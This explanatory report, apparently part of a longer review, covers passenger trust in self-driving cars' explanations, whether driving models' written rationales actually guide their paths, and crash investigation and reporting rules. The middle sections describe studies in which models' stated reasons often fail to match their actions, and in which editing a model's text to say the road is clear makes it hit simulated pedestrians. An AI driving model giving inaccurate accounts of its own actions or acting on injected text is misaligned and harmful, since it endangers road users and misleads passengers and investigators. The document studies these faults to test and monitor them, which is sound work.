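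The groups did differ on how practical they found the system. Both rated it higher with medium information than with low, and the gain was larger among visually impaired participants. With high information, sighted participants' ratings stayed about the same, while those of visually impaired participants fell. Colley and colleagues conclude that information beyond the medium level brings no measurable benefit and increases mental effort. Their results do not support the claim about mental effort, because they report a significant difference in mental load between the two groups but not between information levels.

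Individual comments also make it hard to set one upper limit. A visually impaired participant wanted to switch off the sightseeing information, while a blind participant wanted "a lot more info", including the speed and how much of the journey remained. A sighted participant worried that if the car usually announced pedestrians, a late announcement would make passengers think it had missed one.

### Wrong explanations

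A mistaken message can also make people doubt a car that is driving well. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each participant saw nine situations in three versions with identical driving. In one situation, the car slowed for a pedestrian:

- The accurate version said that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing.
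- The second version gave a wrong reason, that a cyclist was crossing.
- The third version was also wrong about the action, and said that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
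| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The participants' loss of confidence in the driving may have been reasonable, although it surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving had not changed. If a car calls a pedestrian a cyclist, its cameras or software may have misidentified the person, and the next mistake could affect the steering. This inference is sound only if the explanation reflects what the driving system detected. If separate software wrote the message, the error may reveal little about the driving.

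When a message described the wrong action, participants' confidence fell by 0.45 points more if that action would have caused a crash than if the mistake was less dangerous.

The experiment had no version without explanations, so it does not show how many wrong explanations a car can give before giving none would be better. Two thirds of the explanations were wrong, and participants saw all three versions of each situation, which made the mistakes easy to notice. A passenger who hears one wrong message in a hundred might react less strongly, or might miss it while looking at a phone.

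### Reassurance and accurate trust

Most of these studies treat higher trust as a success. Omeiza and colleagues aim instead for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the vehicle can do. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the car always acted reasonably, so the researchers could not test whether participants would have trusted it less if it had explained a bad decision before acting on it.

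The effects of explanations on passengers are harder to judge because participants sat in simulators, wore headsets or watched screens, and knew that the car could not hurt them. That may be why explanations had no effect on anxiety in Du and colleagues' experiment. People may also trust a car more readily when they are in no danger.

Telling people when the car is uncertain can make their trust more accurate. Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2013 in which drivers who saw the car's uncertainty knew more about its limits and were more aware of their situation. A driver can use the warning to prepare to take over. Colley and colleagues rejected the idea for their visually impaired passengers because these passengers could not take over. For them, hearing that the car was unsure of the road ahead might only cause worry. If the car could stop on request, however, the warning would give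 them a reason to ask.

### The wish for control

Many people want control even when they have plenty of information. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine sitting in the driver's seat of an autonomous car. Participants saw still images of two situations and chose what to do at each stage, from letting the car continue to taking over. Half saw a minimal display like a navigation screen, and half saw a display showing everything the car was processing and its next actions.

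On a busy motorway, about 9 percent of passengers took over at first, rising to about 37 percent when another car cut in. On a quiet suburban street, where the car slowed for no visible reason near a hidden school, about 12 percent took over. The amount of information had no significant effect in either situation, even though it might have been expected to help with an unexplained slowdown.

People who took over also tended to keep control. On the motorway, 76 percent of those who took over when the other car cut in were still driving at the next stage. However, they were only choosing answers about pictures, so keeping control took no effort. A tired driver on a real motorway might hand it back sooner.

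*I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) reports a preliminary analysis of the same 206 people. Those who trusted the car more also gave it more autonomy (correlation 0.58). But their trust was fairly stable between the two situations, while the autonomy they allowed in one did not predict what they allowed in the other. One participant wrote, "I feel safe, but i prefer to take over". For such people, the wish for control doesn't come only from a lack of trust, so a more reassuring explanation would not satisfy it.

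Kaufman and colleagues' results are similar. Even with accurate explanations and faultless driving, participants preferred to take control in nearly two thirds of cases. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take control, so designers would have to offer some other way to influence the ride.

### Explaining and offering a choice

Du and colleagues gave participants one kind of influence by having the car ask for permission and drop its plan if they refused. Participants rated the car lower on trust, likability and intelligence than when it explained in advance and then acted. When they ranked the four drives by trust, however, they placed the drive with permission about level with the one with advance explanations, and above the one with late explanations.

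The questions may have made the choice unattractive. A passenger asked "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" has no good reason to say no, and has to answer while a siren approaches. The result is evidence against asking passengers to approve driving decisions that the car should make itself. It is weaker evidence against letting them stop the car when they want to, which Du and colleagues did not test.

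Passengers have more to contribute when they have information the car lacks, as the loan applicant did about the late payments. They may feel sick, recognise that the car is heading for the wrong entrance, or prefer a longer route to a motorway. In such cases, a message about a detour would be more useful if it came with an option to get out early or choose another road. In Colley and colleagues' video, the car announced the detour and the delay but offered no alternative. In Hamid and colleagues' simulation, passengers rated the message about the blocked drop-off point as fairly useful, although the ride was scripted and they could not choose where to stop instead.

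A passenger's request to stop would still need limits, because braking in a motorway lane could cause a crash. The car would have to find a safe place first. An explanation such as "stopping at the next exit" would let the passenger know that the request had worked and how long stopping would take. This would add little to the passenger's workload, because they would hear it only after making a request.

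Some information also helps passengers act without giving them new controls. At the end of the high-information ride in Colley and colleagues' study, the car described its surroundings and said which side passengers could get out on. A blind participant singled this out as valuable. The description did not raise average trust, but it would help a passenger who cannot see the road choose a door.

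## Driving systems' stated reasons and responsibility for crashes

When a car gives its passengers a wrong message, they have reason to doubt its driving only if the process that steers the car also produced the message. Some newer driving models produce both the message and the planned path, and their developers present the message as the reason for the manoeuvre. If it were the actual reason, it would help passengers and, after a crash, investigators.

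### From camera images to a planned path

Engineers call these systems vision-language-action models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one. The model takes in images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It writes a short rationale, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead", then a second component generates a path of 64 points, one for every tenth of a second. Other software turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

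The model draws a text *c* from p(c | x) and then a path *a* from p(a | c, x), where *x* stands for the images and the recent motion. This formula allows the path to depend on the text but doesn't require it. A red light in the images could produce both a sentence about stopping and a path that stops, so the two could agree even if deleting the sentence would not change the path.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, therefore recommends testing these models by intervention. If the text guides the car, changing the text's meaning should change the path predictably, and changing irrelevant words should leave the path unchanged.

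*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives an early example of a driving model whose stated reasoning didn't match its planned path. The researchers added a small sideways error to the background text in the model's input. The model's reasoning stayed correct ("continue accelerating and minor steer"), but its path veered off dangerously. In another scene, the model correctly wrote that it had to wait at a red light but planned to move anyway.

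### Changing the meaning of the reasons

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models for *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed, edited the text each model had written, and measured how far the path moved. One edit changed the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and another deleted the text. Because a model might react to any new wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

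The table gives the average shift along the path in metres. The results for ORION come from 799 scenes in one dataset, and the other results come from 349 real driving events in another.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |

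Reversing ORION's written decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Removing AutoVLA's text had more effect than changing its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but rewriting its decision still moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. This fairly describes ORION and AutoVLA, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison because it removes the model's view of the road. In Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by 2.09 metres on average, which is more than half the width of a typical lane and could cause a collision.

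The researchers also checked whether the unedited text matched the car's own path. AutoVLA's path ended on the side stated in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes from the first dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's text therefore described its path well, even though the text had little effect on the path.

The low figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may be partly due to the measurement. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) avoided this problem by having people compare 150 of the model's rationales with its paths. The reviewers first judged the rationales without seeing the paths and found a third of them unreliable, usually because they described something the images did not support. One rationale described keeping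 distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable rationales, 26 did not match the path.

Only 74 of the 150 outputs combined a sound reason with a matching path. The researchers chose scenes for variety and one person labelled most of them, so the share on ordinary journeys could be quite different. Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matching ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74).

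### Conflicting results for one model

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that the driving model Alpamayo-1.5's written rationale influenced its path. In a scene where a car accelerates through a green light, the researchers replaced the rationale with five others, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, rapid acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five resulting paths were nearly identical. The replacements also had no effect on a second driving model, OpenREAD, when it had images of the road, but its paths began to diverge when the researchers hid the images.

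This test used a single scene, and Chembu and colleagues present it only to show that such a failure can occur. Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond to the text even when the researchers hid both the images and the recent motion. The text may have no influence in that scene, or the replacement text may not have reached the component that generates the path.

The rest of *CausalDriveBench* is much larger, with 7,285 questions about what causes a car's actions. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how closely the models' planned paths followed the real ones, so a model that explains a scene well does not necessarily drive well.

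In June 2026, researchers at Uber reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5 in *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026). They ran the model in a simulator and replaced its text as it drove. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. They then put obstacles in the road and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, though it always stopped for them when its text was left unchanged. Even with the false statement, it stopped for a parked car that filled the lane.

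Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the editing itself did not cause the braking. But NVIDIA trained the model on real roads, and the simulated images were unlike its training data. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this made the model rely more on text than usual, and they regard their figures as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real footage of the kind the model was built for and found a moderate effect. Their estimate, based on hundreds of events, is probably the best guide to how the model normally behaves.

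Agreement between a driving system's text and its actions can be misleading. ORION's text matched its speed changes more consistently than the Alpamayo models' text matched theirs. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues took a text that made ORION brake and shuffled its words into nonsense, the effect was the same. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed the car almost twice as much as the original text.

If a driving model acts on the text it generates, a false sentence can cause a crash. ORION's stated reasons have little effect on its driving, which largely protects it from mistakes in them but also makes them useless as explanations.

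### Binding reasons to actions

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a final training stage in which NVIDIA rewarded the model when its path matched its stated reasoning. This improved consistency by 37 percent on the company's measure. Manalu and colleagues report that the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not gone through this stage, but Alpamayo-1.5 had. Inserting a decision from another scene moved the path by 0.07 metres in the older model and 0.48 metres in the newer one. The final stage probably helped, though Nguyen and colleagues note that the newer model also had more training data and a stronger base model.

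Training may have made Alpamayo-1.5 worse at answering questions. It answered 37 percent of Chembu and colleagues' questions correctly, while a general-purpose model from the family it was built on answered 71 percent. The researchers suspect that the reward trained the model to give only reasons that fit typical driving, but they compared just three training methods and did not retrain any model to check.

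In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), the Chinese carmaker XPeng replaces reasoning written in sentences with codes. The model picks two to six codes, such as RED_LIGHT_HOLD or DECELERATE, from a fixed list, and the path generator uses them along with the images. In lane changes, the average sideways error after six seconds fell from 1.62 metres without any reasoning to 0.65 metres with the codes. The error was 0.77 metres with ordinary sentences, so switching to codes accounts for a small part of the gain.

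XPeng's results show better planning, but they do not show that the codes control the path, because XPeng did not test the effect of changing the codes. The codes also leave out detail that a passenger or investigator might want. For example, HAZARD_YIELD records that the car gave way, but not whether it gave way to a child or a lorry.

Another approach is to detect disagreements between text and path while the car is moving. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that compares each path with the map and uses a second AI model to check whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. The monitor caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms. It cannot catch a dangerous path that matches a dangerous reason.

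### Reasoning takes time

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), a car travels 10 metres during half a second of reasoning. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds in road tests, or about 2 metres of travel at that speed. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a median of 2.0 seconds (40 metres) for Alpamayo-1.5 on the researchers' own vehicle, against a deadline of 1.2 seconds. With display software also running, the model took 4.5 seconds (about 90 metres). These times depend heavily on hardware and settings, so a laboratory figure does not guarantee the same speed on the road.

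While it waits, the car keeps steering by its previous plan, which does not account for a pedestrian who has just stepped out. Small delays can matter a lot. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving network completed at least 92 percent of its routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but no more than 8 percent with 200 milliseconds.

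Using short codes instead of a written rationale reduces the delay. XPeng measured 3.25 milliseconds for each piece of text on a data-centre processor, so a rationale of 80 pieces takes 260 milliseconds and six codes take about 20. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 5.2 metres while the system generates the rationale, compared with 0.4 metres for the codes.

A developer could also have the car act first and write the explanation afterwards. That would remove the delay, but the explanation could not have caused the braking and would need separate evidence that it was true. Tang and colleagues suggest combining compact internal reasoning for controlling the car with a faithful written record for people.

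### What a crash investigator needs

Suppose that a car with such a model hits a cyclist at a junction. Its log contains the sentence "Slow down for the cyclist crossing ahead", but the car did not slow down. Investigators would need several kinds of evidence:

- Camera, radar and other sensor recordings show where the cyclist was and whether the car could have detected them.
- The control state shows whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in charge, and whether anyone tried to take over.
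- Speed, steering and brake data show whether the car carried out its planned path.
- The exact software version lets engineers reproduce the decision.
- Records of the operator's conduct show whether staff were watching, what instructions they gave, and whether the company had ignored earlier warnings.

The stated reason suggests that the system recognised the cyclist and that the fault came later, perhaps in the planned path or the brakes. Without that lead, engineers might spend weeks examining the cameras first.

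But the lead could be false, because the model might have written the sentence from an image taken seconds earlier or planned its path without using the sentence. The fault might also lie in the software between the model's reasoning and the controls. *Patronus* (2026) reports an audit of its own driving system in which correct reasoning often failed to reach the controls, for example because prompts were cut short or the model ignored the required format.

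The parties to a dispute could also misuse the sentence by drawing conclusions that don't follow from the text alone. The manufacturer might present it as proof that the car was driving carefully. If the log had instead contained a false statement that the road was empty, the cyclist's lawyer might treat that statement as the cause of the crash.

Investigators could test whether the sentence guided the car by replaying the recorded inputs through the same software version, using the methods of Manalu and colleagues. They would first check that the model produced the same path. Then they would change the sentence and, separately, erase the cyclist from the images. If erasing the cyclist changed the path but changing the sentence did not, the sentence did not guide the car. Some path generators start from random numbers, so the log would also have to include those numbers.

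### Recording and reporting rules

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the time and, for some events, a coded reason, such as driver braking or system failure. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. They can use these entries to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the software steered the car as it did.

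UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The draft requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is safe and to monitor and report on its performance on the road.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is in control. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share data. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent new ones, not to assign blame. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone later dies or is seriously injured. The government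 planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and regulations will set out what vehicles must record.

The United States relies on a standing order that its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, first issued in 2021. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report the most serious ones, including those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. The report includes a description of the crash, which a person at the company normally writes. The order does not require the vehicle to generate reasons.

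### The Cruise crash

One accident that Yu and colleagues cite as a warning happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The human driver fled.

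Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their findings were published in January 2024. Video showed that the other driver had caused the first impact. The taxi's records showed that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. The woman's legs were in view of one of the taxi's cameras throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

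Cruise's software did not write rationales. If it had, the log might have contained "Pulling over after a side collision". That entry would have described the software's decision accurately and helped engineers find the fault quickly. But it would have misdescribed the crash, and anyone who relied on it alone would not have known that a woman was under the car.

The recordings also showed that Cruise had not been fully honest with regulators. Its first written reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems interfered, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal regulator over its incomplete reports, and another $500,000 after admitting to prosecutors that it had submitted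 a false report.
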